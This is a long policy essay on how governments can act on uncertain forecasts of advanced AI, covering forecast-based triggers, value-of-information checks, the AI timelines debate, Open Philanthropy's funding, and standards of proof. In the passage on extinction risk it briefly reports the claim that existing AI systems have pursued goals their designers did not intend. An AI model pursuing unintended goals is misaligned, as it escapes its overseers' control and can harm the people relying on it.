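Aid agencies have already built staged options around forecasts. Money used to arrive only after a flood because donors hesitated to pay for a disaster that was likely but not certain. The German Red Cross' *What is Forecast-based Financing?* explains that, under forecast-based financing, agencies agree in advance on the money, the forecast threshold that releases it and who will do what, and write this into an Early Action Protocol.

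PreventionWeb's *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action* lists the steps for setting a threshold. Planners first study the damage from earlier floods or storms, who is exposed and which households would suffer most. They compare the available forecasts by past performance, reliability and how much notice each gives. Then they decide how severe an event must be to trigger action and work out its return period, the average time between events of that size. A fund can use the return period to estimate how often it will pay. For example, a flood with a return period of five years has a 20 percent chance of happening in any one year.

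According to the Anticipation Hub, some agencies release money automatically when a forecast reaches a set value, some rely on expert judgement, and others combine the two, depending on the hazard.

False alarms are a continuing worry. A 2025 review by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, the IFRC's *Pilot phase Review*, counts them among the risks to the financial future of its simplified protocols. An official planning for AI should expect the same pressure. In the ministry's example, 46 percent of warnings are false alarms, and acting on them is still right. Once the ministry has spent the first 3, the remaining 17 prevents a loss of 60, so the threshold for paying it is

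17 ÷ 60 = 28 percent

The sign raises the probability of arrival to 54 percent, well above that threshold. Even a weaker sign that raised it only to 30 percent would justify the payment, although the ministry would then act in vain seven times out of ten. The ministry would be wise to tell parliament this before the first false alarm.

A ministry can copy the agreement on money and responsibilities more easily than the method of setting the threshold. Planners can check a flood forecast against decades of data on river levels and damage. Advanced AI has no such record, so the 70 and 20 percent in the ministry's example would be somebody's judgement.

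### Triggers for AI policy

In their review, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare contingency plans for the near-term arrival of AGI and set explicit triggers for reassessing their policies. The triggers should be concrete and observable, like their examples of AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But they caution against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

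The two pieces of advice are compatible, since a trigger can require officials to reconsider a decision without fixing the outcome in advance. But the ministry's staged option is worth having only if the later 17 is paid when a warning comes. If the ministry ignored four warnings in ten at random, the option's expected loss would be 25.0, the same as waiting. If it ignored more than that, it would do better to wait without spending the first 3.

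Sarma and colleagues cite past experience to support their caution. AI has passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years, and spread to consumers very quickly, but none of these milestones by itself changed policy dramatically. The milestones may have been poor triggers, but it is equally possible that governments did not act on the warnings because they had not committed to do so in advance, which would be an argument for trip wires.

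Reviewing each warning before spending the money can filter out false alarms, but it can also delay the response to real ones. A review that filtered out half the false alarms would lower the ministry's expected loss by about 1.3. A delay that made one in six of the useful warnings useless would raise it by about the same amount. A short review with a deadline is therefore probably better than an automatic payment or an open-ended discussion. The ministry could set aside the 17 in advance and release it after, say, 30 days unless a named official gives written reasons for refusing.

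Policymakers should choose indicators that fit the policy's purpose. Security measures need a sign that a dangerous capability exists. Sarma and colleagues note that leading developers' own safety frameworks tighten precautions when a model shows specific dangerous abilities, not when it goes on sale. Even when a model shows such an ability, Sarma and colleagues want officials to ask whether it helps attackers more than defenders outside the laboratory. For a wider view, they suggest tracking five things: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, measurable economic benefits, spending on computing, and abilities that matter for national security.

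They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. The companies can measure it far better than anyone else, but each has reasons to keep its figures private, such as competition and fear of regulation. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies agree on common measures, either voluntarily or through arrangements with governments. Without the companies' figures, outsiders would have to infer how much research is automated from indirect evidence, and the ministry's sign would be less reliable.

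Leading tests also often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, so a trigger tied to a single test score may go off for the wrong reason or become meaningless before the ministry needs it. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals. They add that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. A ministry that checks once a year will notice a sign six months late on average, compared with about six weeks if it checks every quarter. The extra delay may mean that a two-year programme isn't ready in time.

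## Checking whether a better forecast would change anything

A ministry can ask a sensible question and get an accurate forecast without making a better decision. Sometimes this is because no plausible forecast would move the probability across a threshold at which the ministry would act differently. There are other causes, and officials can check for most of them before paying for a forecast. As before, the calculations about the ministry below are illustrative.

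### Five checks before paying for a forecast

1. Is one option best at every credible probability? A ministry that can stage its spending should do so anywhere between 19 and 51 percent, so it gains nothing from a study that could only move its estimate from 25 to 45. An agency deciding whether to hire people who understand AI is in a similar position, since it needs them for the systems already in use.

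2. Can anyone with authority act in time? The first forecasting team's report was worth 4 to a ministry that could start preparing at once. If parliament released the money in time on only half of the occasions when the ministry asked, the report would be worth 2. If the budget were fixed for all five years, it would be worth nothing.

3. Is the doubt about when AI will arrive, or about what works? Suppose the ministry's probability has risen to 60 percent, and its programme is equally likely to prevent a loss of 100 or of only 20. A forecast that would move the probability to 50 or 70 percent has no value, because the ministry would prepare in both cases. A trial that showed how well the programme works would be worth 4, because half the time it would stop the ministry from spending 20 to prevent an expected loss of 12.

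4. Will the person who decides read the forecast and believe it? An "early" report from the first team should raise the ministry's probability from 25 to 54 percent. A minister who distrusts the team and moves only a quarter of the way gets to 32 percent, just under the threshold of one third. She waits, and the whole value of the report is lost.

5. Does the forecast cost more in money or delay than it saves? Suppose arrival is equally likely in each of the five years and the team needs a year to report. A fifth of the arrivals would then come before the report did, and its value would fall from 4 to 2.6. A study priced at 3 would be worth buying if it were instant, but not if it took a year.

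### The argument over AI timelines

People who work on AI risk call forecasts of when AGI will arrive "timelines", and they have argued for years about whether to spend so much effort on them. Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, made the sceptical case in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He thought early surveys and models had been valuable because they showed that AGI this century was a serious possibility, but that slightly better evidence of the same kind would persuade few of the remaining doubters and change few plans. Assessing the risks of new systems, getting competent people into government and starting on regulation all seemed urgent to him whether AGI was near or fairly distant. He accepted that plans would depend on whether AGI was one year or a hundred years away.

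His most useful evidence comes from a correct forecast. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, but he says this foresight didn't help them prepare all that much. Somebody still had to examine each system as it appeared, and some of the risks were impossible to anticipate. Companies had to coordinate, and people who had ignored the earlier projections had to be told again. This is one insider's recollection and concerns a lead time of about two years, but it is a good example of how an accurate forecast can fall short on the second and fourth checks.

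Brundage said he would change his mind if someone produced realistic cases in which a reasonable difference in timelines led to a very different policy. Carl Shulman offered one in the comments. Some projects, such as funding a preferred AI laboratory at the frontier, could absorb nearly all of a philanthropic community's money. If the chance of AGI within ten years doubles, it is worth spending twice as much for the same result, because the result is twice as likely to be needed. Similarly, the ministry should pay at most 15 to prevent a loss of 60 when the probability is 25 percent, and at most 30 when it is 50 percent. Shulman added that a technology which needs 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage replied that if he were rewriting the post, he would probably include the spending case as a prominent counterexample.

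Other readers said that timelines affected their own work. A technical researcher wrote that with five years left he would scale up the best existing safety methods, with ten he would look for new concepts, and with twenty he would put more into training people and clarifying the problem. He guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers were in his position. A career adviser reported saying "it all depends on AI timelines" about once a week. So Brundage's conclusion seems right for the cheap, broadly useful measures he had in mind, which have low thresholds for action, but it doesn't apply to large bets or to people choosing between a quick project and a slow one.

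The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, went further in 2025, arguing that the risk of catastrophe had been unacceptable for years and that a strategy that changes with each new model is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She also described people dropping good projects that would peak in 2029 and spending months looking for faster, worse ones, as if work unfinished by the median forecast date had no value.

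She is right that it is a mistake to stop counting at the median. Suppose a slow project does 2, 4 and 6 units of good in its first three years, a quick one does 3 each year, and there is an even chance that AI makes both useless after the second year. The slow project is worth 9 on average and the quick one 7.5, but someone who counts only the first two years will value both at 6. To see the difference, though, she has to estimate the chance that the third year will count, and that estimate is itself a forecast.

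A reply to her listed decisions that do depend on timing. Campaigners need to know whether the present American administration will make the most important choices about AI, and whether the people making them will remember what people said in 2025. Students have to decide whether they have time for several years of training, and philanthropists have to decide when to spend. If the systems that matter most will arrive soon, they will probably resemble today's, which makes research on today's systems more relevant. The reply also argued that many officials are not yet convinced that powerful AI may come within a decade, and that well-grounded forecasts have helped get their attention.

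A pause makes sense whatever the arrival date only to someone who already thinks the danger justifies the drawbacks of pausing at every credible probability. An official who isn't sure of that still has to estimate how likely the danger is and how soon it could come.

### Medians and near-term probabilities

Ryan Greenblatt, who often writes about AI timelines, thinks that moderate differences in median timelines matter little, so someone who expects AGI in 15 years should do much the same as someone who expects it in six. But in his view, strategy should change a good deal if the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rises from 20 to 50 percent. He would rather argue about how fast AI will improve once it is doing the research.

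Whether he is right about the medians depends on what options the decision maker has. As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of arrival is the same each year until it happens. A median of six years then implies a 44 percent chance of arrival within five years, and a median of 15 implies 21 percent. A ministry that can only prepare or wait should prepare in the first case and wait in the second. If it can also stage its spending, staging is the best choice in both cases, so the difference between the medians doesn't change the decision.

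One reader answered Greenblatt with a different defence of timeline research, arguing that its main product is a model people can update quickly when something happens, and that without one they wouldn't know which facts to watch for. That would help with the staged option, which requires somebody who can recognise a warning when it comes.

### From a prediction to a strategy

Anton Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, agrees that forecasts have hardly affected policy, but blames the people who should have used them. He describes a pipeline from prediction through political strategy to advocacy, and says that almost nobody works on the strategy. His example is the push for AI safety policy in 2023. Campaigners failed to foresee that AI's growing economic uses would turn governments against restrictions, or that close ties to one political party would put their gains at risk when power changed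 hands. They backed rules that regulated models according to computing power, although that measure was becoming less precise, and he thinks this contributed to the veto of California's SB 1047. He also thinks some campaigners lost credibility by exaggerating near-term harms.

He expects timing to matter more for AI than for most policy. The technology can make a proposal obsolete while people are still drafting it, and politicians have few settled positions. Real chances to pass a law come briefly after events such as the first major misuse or visible job losses. He proposes that each organisation bet on one course of events. A group that expected mass unemployment to come first would build ties with trade unions and write labour policy now, accepting that it might become irrelevant if something else came first.

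Most of the failures on Leicht's list were failures to predict politics, and a better date for AGI would have prevented few of them. These failures are also easier to see in hindsight. His remedy suits a movement with many organisations, since some will have bet correctly. A country has only one ministry for the job, and that ministry can't risk being prepared for one course of events and useless in the others. It can still use the middle step of his remedy by asking what it would propose, and to whom, in the month after each warning sign.

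### What is known about officials' use of forecasts

The evidence on whether officials use forecasts is thin and mostly anecdotal. Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. Michael Story, who worked there, recalls Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, saying that some of the most useful material he circulated during the pandemic was plain explanation of what was going on, not forecasting. It helped people think about their options. An official facing an outbreak wants to know how the disease spreads and what would stop it, as well as how many cases to expect. Some investors have the same complaint. Wei Li, chief investment strategist at BlackRock, called single-number forecasts over strategic horizons "basically pointless" and said the firm was turning to scenarios.

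Forecasts have been better at attracting attention than at changing policy. According to Brundage, several official government reports had mentioned AGI without dismissing it by 2022. One of his readers had seen acquaintances take AI risk more seriously after reading forecasts than after reading about the technical problem of making AI safe. According to one count, more than 5 million people had read the scenario *AI 2027* by the end of 2025. None of this shows that any government chose a different policy because of a forecast, and AI systems themselves could have drawn the attention, particularly after ChatGPT.

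The disaster funds described earlier are still the clearest examples of forecasts being used. The agencies that run them agree in advance on what a forecast will trigger, so officials don't have to decide how to respond after they read a probability. The ministry could do at least part of this.

### Did a wrong date misdirect a funder?

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is a rare case where we can ask whether a better forecast would have changed real spending. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, estimated when training a transformative AI system would become affordable. She based the amount of computing required on comparisons with biology, such as the human brain and evolution. Her median estimate was about 2050.

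Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this did serious damage. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that a median timeline of 30 years or more and a risk of ruin below 10 percent had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding and crowded out sounder views. He recalled staff telling him to expect decisions about MIRI's grants to rest on roughly those beliefs. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and greater fear of ruin had directed substantial money before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and said that staff disagreeing in discussion would not count.

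The replies partly support him on what people believed. One researcher, who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy and claimed some non-public knowledge, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10 percent risk fairly described Open Philanthropy's views around 2020. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, had defended Cotra's method at the time. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky 2021), he valued it for setting limits on the date, and he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

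The charge fits others less well. Yudkowsky had also made it against the effective altruists at Oxford, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Toby Ord replied by citing a 2017 exercise he ran with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their eight median dates for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle of the group was 2034. The philosopher William MacAskill remembered close advisers to Open Philanthropy who expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

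We also don't know that Cotra's date of 2050 was wrong. Matthew Barnett pointed out in a reply to Yudkowsky that she was forecasting AI that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. His own median date for such AI is about 2045. In much of the dispute, participants treat her date as a forecast of AGI, which most people define less strictly.

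It is harder to tell whether a different median would have changed the grants. The fullest accounts are replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong. The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 wrote that he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, and could sympathise with estimates of 40 or 50 percent. He considered anything from 10 to 50 percent enough to justify urgent action, and had spent much of his time asking what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. Another commenter estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios where AI arrived earlier and more dangerously than the organisation's median implied, because staff thought they could do more good in those cases. The commenter cited a 2016 statement that a chance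 above 10 percent within 20 years was an important reason for giving the subject such priority.

If these accounts are right, the median had little influence on which projects the organisation chose. Staff were instead acting on the probability of early arrival, which can be high enough to matter even when the median is decades away. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (MacAskill and Taylor, 2026) questions the belief that early arrival offers the best opportunities.

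By Shulman's reasoning, moving from a 10 to a 50 percent chance by 2036 could justify spending five times as much on the same project. The former head of the AI work replied that people with the shortest timelines had wanted him to spend faster and to favour technical research over policy. He still thinks both would have been mistakes, even if AGI turns out to be a year away. In another reply, someone recalled few projects in 2020 that were ready to use money to change public opinion about AI. If good projects were scarce, a better forecast would have helped little, and finding or creating projects would have helped more.

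Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that researchers know what their funder believes and write accordingly, so even with money given "just in case" AI comes early, they still write for people who think it won't. By contrast, the researcher from the funded centre recalled his frustration when someone from Open Philanthropy refused to tell him their view on a question in case grantees adopted it. Another reader said that Open Philanthropy had reportedly considered giving MIRI itself between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. Concern about reputation appears to have determined the amount, and a forecast with an earlier median date might not have changed it.

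All of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer, speaking years later. A better test would be to go through the grants that Open Philanthropy rejected or cut between 2016 and 2022 and work out which ones its own staff would have approved if their median forecast had been 2035. Nobody in the discussion did that. On the evidence offered, Yudkowsky has a fair case about the organisation's stated median but a weak one about its choice of projects. He also complains that a respected funder's late date reassured everyone else. The grant records couldn't settle that, because it concerns the forecast's effect on its readers.

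### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast about a technology may affect how it develops. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers came to plan around "Moore's law", each expecting the others to keep to the schedule, so it became partly a target. The forecast's success is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. A published AI trend could also help bring about the progress it predicts if investors and developers treated it as the pace to match.

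People worried about AI have feared this for some time. One participant in the Open Philanthropy discussion described a private talk given in 2018 by two people close to the organisation. The speakers took early arrival seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they thought open discussion would convince others that AI was important to get into without convincing them that it was dangerous. Their silence also kept the forecast from people who might have used it to prepare. As a partial remedy, a reader suggested publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a secret forecast, so that its author can later prove what she believed.

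The ministry can roughly estimate how large such an effect would have to be. Suppose it publishes the first team's report, and each "early" report sets off a race that raises the chance of AI arriving by 10 percentage points. The team reports "early" 32.5 percent of the time. A prepared ministry loses 40 more if AI arrives than if it doesn't, so the race reduces the report's value to the ministry by 0.325 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.3, from 4 to 2.7. A neighbouring country that has no programme and can't start one loses 100 if AI arrives, so it loses 3.25 on average from the race. Together, the two countries would be better off without the report. If the ministry kept the report to itself, it would gain the full 4 and its neighbour would lose nothing.

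Publication can do harm even when it has no effect on the event. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed how in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, each person has a private estimate of some quantity and also sees a public one. Each wants to be right, but also wants to match what everyone else does. Since everyone sees the public estimate, it is a good guide to what others will do, and people give it more weight than its accuracy deserves:

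weight on the public estimate = A ÷ [A + (1 − r) × B]

A and B are the precisions of the public and private estimates, where precision is one divided by the average squared error. The variable r is the share of a person's concern that goes to matching others.

Suppose many agencies each have their own estimate of when AI will arrive, with a typical error of one year, and a published forecast has a typical error of two years. All the errors are independent. Agencies that cared only about accuracy would give the published forecast a weight of 20 percent, and their average squared error would fall from 1 to 0.8. If they cared three quarters about matching one another and one quarter about accuracy, they would give it a weight of 50 percent, and their average squared error would rise to 1.25, which is worse than if no forecast had been published.

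Lars Svensson objected in 2006 that publishing a forecast does harm only when the model is given unlikely values. When the public estimate is at least as accurate as each private one, publishing it always helps in this model. In the example, a published forecast with a typical error of one year would cut the average squared error to 0.68, despite the pressure to conform. The forecast does harm only if its typical error is more than about 1.4 times that of the agencies' own estimates. George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan (2004) questioned another assumption, that matching others does not benefit society as a whole. They studied investments that are worth more when others invest too, and found that better public information can then raise welfare by helping people coordinate. Governments trying to agree on common safety rules may be in that position.

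Most ministries have no private estimate of when AI will arrive that is better than the published surveys and trends, so the effect Morris and Shin describe poses little risk to them. But if a security agency has seen developers' unpublished results and sets them aside to plan for the same date as everyone else, the published forecast will have made its decisions worse.

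## Weighing reasonable doubt about a forecast

Someone will object to almost any forecast before the ministry acts on it, and some objections will be good. A reasonable doubt is a specific, defensible reason to think a forecast may be wrong, such as that the recent trend reflects a spending boom that is about to end. The objection that nobody can know the future does not count, because it applies just as well to a forecast that nothing will happen.

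A good objection to a forecast raises the question of how far the doubt should move the probability, and the separate question of how high the probability must be before the ministry acts. People often treat these as one question when they call a forecast "too uncertain to act on". The ministry calculations below are again illustrative.

### How far an objection should move the probability

Return to the original choice between preparing and waiting, and suppose a trend implies a 50 percent chance that advanced AI will arrive within five years. A critic says the trend is a spending boom. The ministry should state her objection precisely enough for someone to disagree with it, then estimate how likely she is to be right and what the forecast would be if she is. The new probability is a weighted average:

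new probability = (chance the objection is wrong × original forecast) + (chance it is right × forecast if it is right)

If the objection is 40 percent likely to be right and would cut the forecast from 50 to 10 percent, the adjusted forecast is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 percent. That is just above the action threshold of one third, so the ministry still prepares. It should wait only if the objection is more than about 42 percent likely to be right. A ministry that could also stage its spending would do so at 34 percent, and would stop preparing altogether only if the objection were at least about 77 percent likely to be right.

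Critics often don't say what they would forecast instead, but the right decision depends on it. If this critic's forecast were 30 percent rather than 10 percent, the ministry should prepare unless it was more than 83 percent sure she was right.

At 34 percent the two options are almost equally good, so finding out whether she is right would be useful. The ministry would wait if she was right and prepare if she wasn't, with an average expected loss of 28. Its best choice without knowing has an expected loss of 33.6, so settling the objection would reduce the expected loss by 5.6.

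Some critics object to the forecast question rather than the probability. Sarma and colleagues discuss the view that AGI is not a coherent threshold, because a system can write code like an expert and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. A system that outperforms people in 80 percent of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition covering every task is still coherent. The ministry's definition requires only "most" valuable work, so somebody has to decide how to count the work, and lowering the probability wouldn't help with that decision.

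### Counting each doubt once

A ministry that hears doubts from only one side can make the wrong choice. Suppose it thinks the critic is 50 percent likely to be right. That doubt alone would lower the probability to 30 percent and make waiting the better choice. A second critic says that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the forecast should be 80 percent. The ministry gives her a 20 percent chance of being right and assumes that the two critics can't both be right. The probability becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 36 percent, and the ministry should prepare.

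Other doubts are already included in the forecast. For example, one objection is that AI is better at programming than at other things. The ministry's 50 percent estimate from the trend accounts for this, because it is based on only a 55 percent chance that models with a work-year horizon can also do most other valuable work. Lowering the 50 percent for the same reason would count the doubt twice. If a critic has new evidence on the point, the ministry should lower the 55 percent instead. Waiting would be better only if that figure fell below 37 percent. Similarly, the average of an expert survey already includes the answers of the sceptics who took part.

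Several objections may also count as one if they rest on the same assumption. Suppose three critics give different reasons for expecting the trend to stop. Each has a 20 percent chance of being right, and if any of them is right, the forecast should be 10 percent. If their reasons are independent, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one critic is right, so the overall forecast falls to about 30 percent and the ministry waits. But if all three assume that investors will soon lose patience with AI, they are right or wrong together. The chance that they are right is then 20 percent, so the overall forecast is 42 percent and the ministry prepares.

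### Doubt about reassuring forecasts

The same averaging can make a small risk larger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming that its main argument is correct. They were writing about safety reports on particle physics experiments. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

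The 2017 paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* applies this to the Large Hadron Collider. It cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, so one in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed.

Ord and his co-authors also apply the argument to their own claim. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the example, the risk would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. This reasoning need not prohibit everything, provided that someone has to estimate how likely disaster would be if the reassuring argument failed. Some readers worried that it would, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but the chance of disaster from dropping a pencil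 is practically zero even if the argument for its safety fails.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more everyday example in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). If an election model gave the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, Alexander would be much less confident of a win, because the model itself might be wrong. Doubt about an argument moves the probability towards what we would believe without it. This doubt should make the ministry less sure of both an adviser who says that AI will certainly arrive within five years and one who says that it can't.

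### How sure a jury has to be

The phrase "reasonable doubt" comes from criminal trials, where it says how sure a jury must be before it convicts. The law professor John Kaplan derived such a standard from the costs of error in "Decision Theory and the Fact-Finding Process" (1968). *The Uncertainty of Proof*, a 1976 article on the subject, sets out the steps. Let P be the probability of guilt, Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. Convicting has an expected harm of (1 − P) × Di and acquitting has an expected harm of P × Dg. The jury should convict when acquitting is worse, which means when

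P > 1 ÷ (1 + Dg ÷ Di)

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91 percent. In a civil case, where mistakes in either direction are usually considered equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The ministry's threshold comes from the same formula.

| Decision | Harm of acting by mistake | Harm of failing to act by mistake | Threshold |
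|---|---|---|---|
| Convict in a criminal trial | 10 | 1 | 91 percent |
| Find for the plaintiff in a civil trial | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Prepare for advanced AI (illustrative) | 20 | 40 | 33 percent |

An official who wants proof beyond reasonable doubt that AI will arrive is applying the standard in the first row to a decision that belongs in the third. At a probability of 60 percent, she would wait and accept an expected loss of 60, although preparing would reduce it to 44. The criminal standard would suit the ministry only if preparing unnecessarily were ten times as bad as being caught unprepared, which would require the programme to cost about 55 instead of 20.

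MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan*, a set of lecture notes on the article, suggests another reason for the difference between the two kinds of trial. A criminal court can choose to punish nobody, but once someone has suffered a loss, a civil court that refuses compensation has decided that the plaintiff will bear it. The ministry's position is closer to the civil court's, because waiting leaves people exposed to whatever happens.

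Kaplan didn't want judges to give jurors a numerical threshold for conviction. Telling them to convict above 99.5 percent certainty would sound like permission to convict one innocent person in 200, and he thought the right figure should vary with the crime and even with the defendant. American courts do vary the standard of proof to some extent. They require "clear and convincing" evidence, more than the ordinary civil standard, before they find that someone committed fraud or take away citizenship. So there is no single level of certainty that the evidence about AI has to reach.

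### Expected benefit and statistical significance

Scientists have their own standard of proof, statistical significance. A result usually meets it if data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when there was no real effect. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton argued that this standard should not decide which treatments a health service pays for. As *CMA or CEA?* restates his argument, the service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is significant.

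*A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* gives the usual definition:

net benefit = health gained × what the service will pay for a unit of health − cost

If a health service will pay 30,000 for a year of healthy life, a new treatment expected to add a tenth of a year at an extra cost of 2,000 has an expected net benefit of 1,000. Refusing it because the trial result was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level means choosing the old treatment, which the same evidence suggests is worse. In Claxton's approach, uncertainty matters mainly for deciding whether to pay for more research.

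A stricter or looser significance test would not fix the problem, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) shows in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*. Someone who initially expects an innovation to have no benefit on average, but allows for a spread of σ around that, should adopt it when

estimated benefit > C × [1 + (s ÷ σ)²]

where C is the cost and s is the standard error, a measure of how noisy the estimate is. A significance test instead asks whether the estimate is more than some fixed multiple of s, usually about 2. Take a cost of 1 and a σ of 2. With a noisy study (s = 1), an estimate of 1.5 is enough to justify adoption but fails the test. With a precise study (s = 0.2), an estimate of 0.6 passes the test easily, but the innovation costs more than it is worth. The test doesn't include the cost, so no choice of multiple makes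 the two rules agree.

This position has support among statisticians. Slides from an Australian clinical trials body, ACTA (2026), repeat the American Statistical Association's principle that policy decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. But statistical tests are still useful before the decision. *Decision curve analysis* points out that researchers rely on them to choose which drugs are worth comparing, and that a prediction model built mostly on noise can look useful in a calculation of net benefit. Before the ministry uses the 50 percent figure in its own calculation, it is reasonable to ask whether the trend behind it is more than noise.

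Claxton's rule also works best for choices that are easy to reverse. When a choice is hard to undo, the value of keeping the alternative open is a reason to wait, as in the example of the undeveloped land.

### Whether the state may act on a contested probability

Even lawyers who like decision theory hesitate to let it decide how the state treats people. Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that courts should not generally use mathematical methods, even if they made trials more accurate, because these methods conflict too deeply with other values. Jellema's *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2025) discusses a case closer to forecasting, in which courts restrict someone because of a crime he might commit. Several legal systems have not yet settled how probable the crime must be.

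The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) raise a similar worry about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They discuss the probability of human extinction, not the probability that advanced AI arrives, but the two are connected because the loss from being unprepared depends on how much harm advanced AI might do.

They start from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike a tipster at a horse race, a government that stops companies from releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, owes an explanation to the people who would have benefited. It has no right to ask them to give up those benefits if it can offer only a forecaster's hunch.

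The law professor Matthew Tokson replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024) that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge amount of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. His examples show that it is normal for governments to act without precise probabilities, though not that every such action was justified.

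Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts a forecast when the stakes are lower, for instance when a government prepares for economic disruption. So they ask for more justification when a policy has greater downsides, much as a threshold rises with them. An official who shares their concern about coercion could count it among those downsides, which would raise the threshold. Or the official may see freedom from coercion as a limit that no expected benefit can override, in which case calculating a threshold won't settle the argument. But the people a policy would have protected can also ask why it wasn't adopted, and it's not obvious that they must accept disagreement about the forecast as a reason.

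### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor believe a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often to expect a large one, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because of her record.

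They argue that a track record can't establish skill at forecasting rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 percent. To tell which is better, an observer would need around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

The estimates also differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with the middle half of experts between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

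Tokson answers that people can estimate the probability of each step leading to an unprecedented event and multiply those probabilities. For human extinction caused by AI, the steps are that someone builds AI with more general ability than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then destroys us. Each step has partial precedents. AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct.

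Splitting an estimate into parts makes it easier to criticise, but not necessarily more accurate. If the three parts were 50, 20 and 30 percent, each assuming the ones before it, the product would be 3 percent. If each could be half or double its stated value, the product could be anything from about 0.4 to 24 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown any of these numbers to be reliable. Tokson overstates the agreement among experts when he says most put the risk at 10 percent or more. If he means the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer reached 10 percent on only one of its four questions on the subject.

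Unreliable forecasts can still be enough to settle some policy choices. If a restriction is worth adopting only when the risk of extinction exceeds 20 percent, the estimates of the median expert and the median superforecaster don't justify it, and neither does the 12 percent estimate of the more worried experts. If the threshold is 1 percent, the median expert's estimate justifies the measure but the median superforecaster's does not, so the quality of the estimates matters a great deal.

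### Who has to prove what

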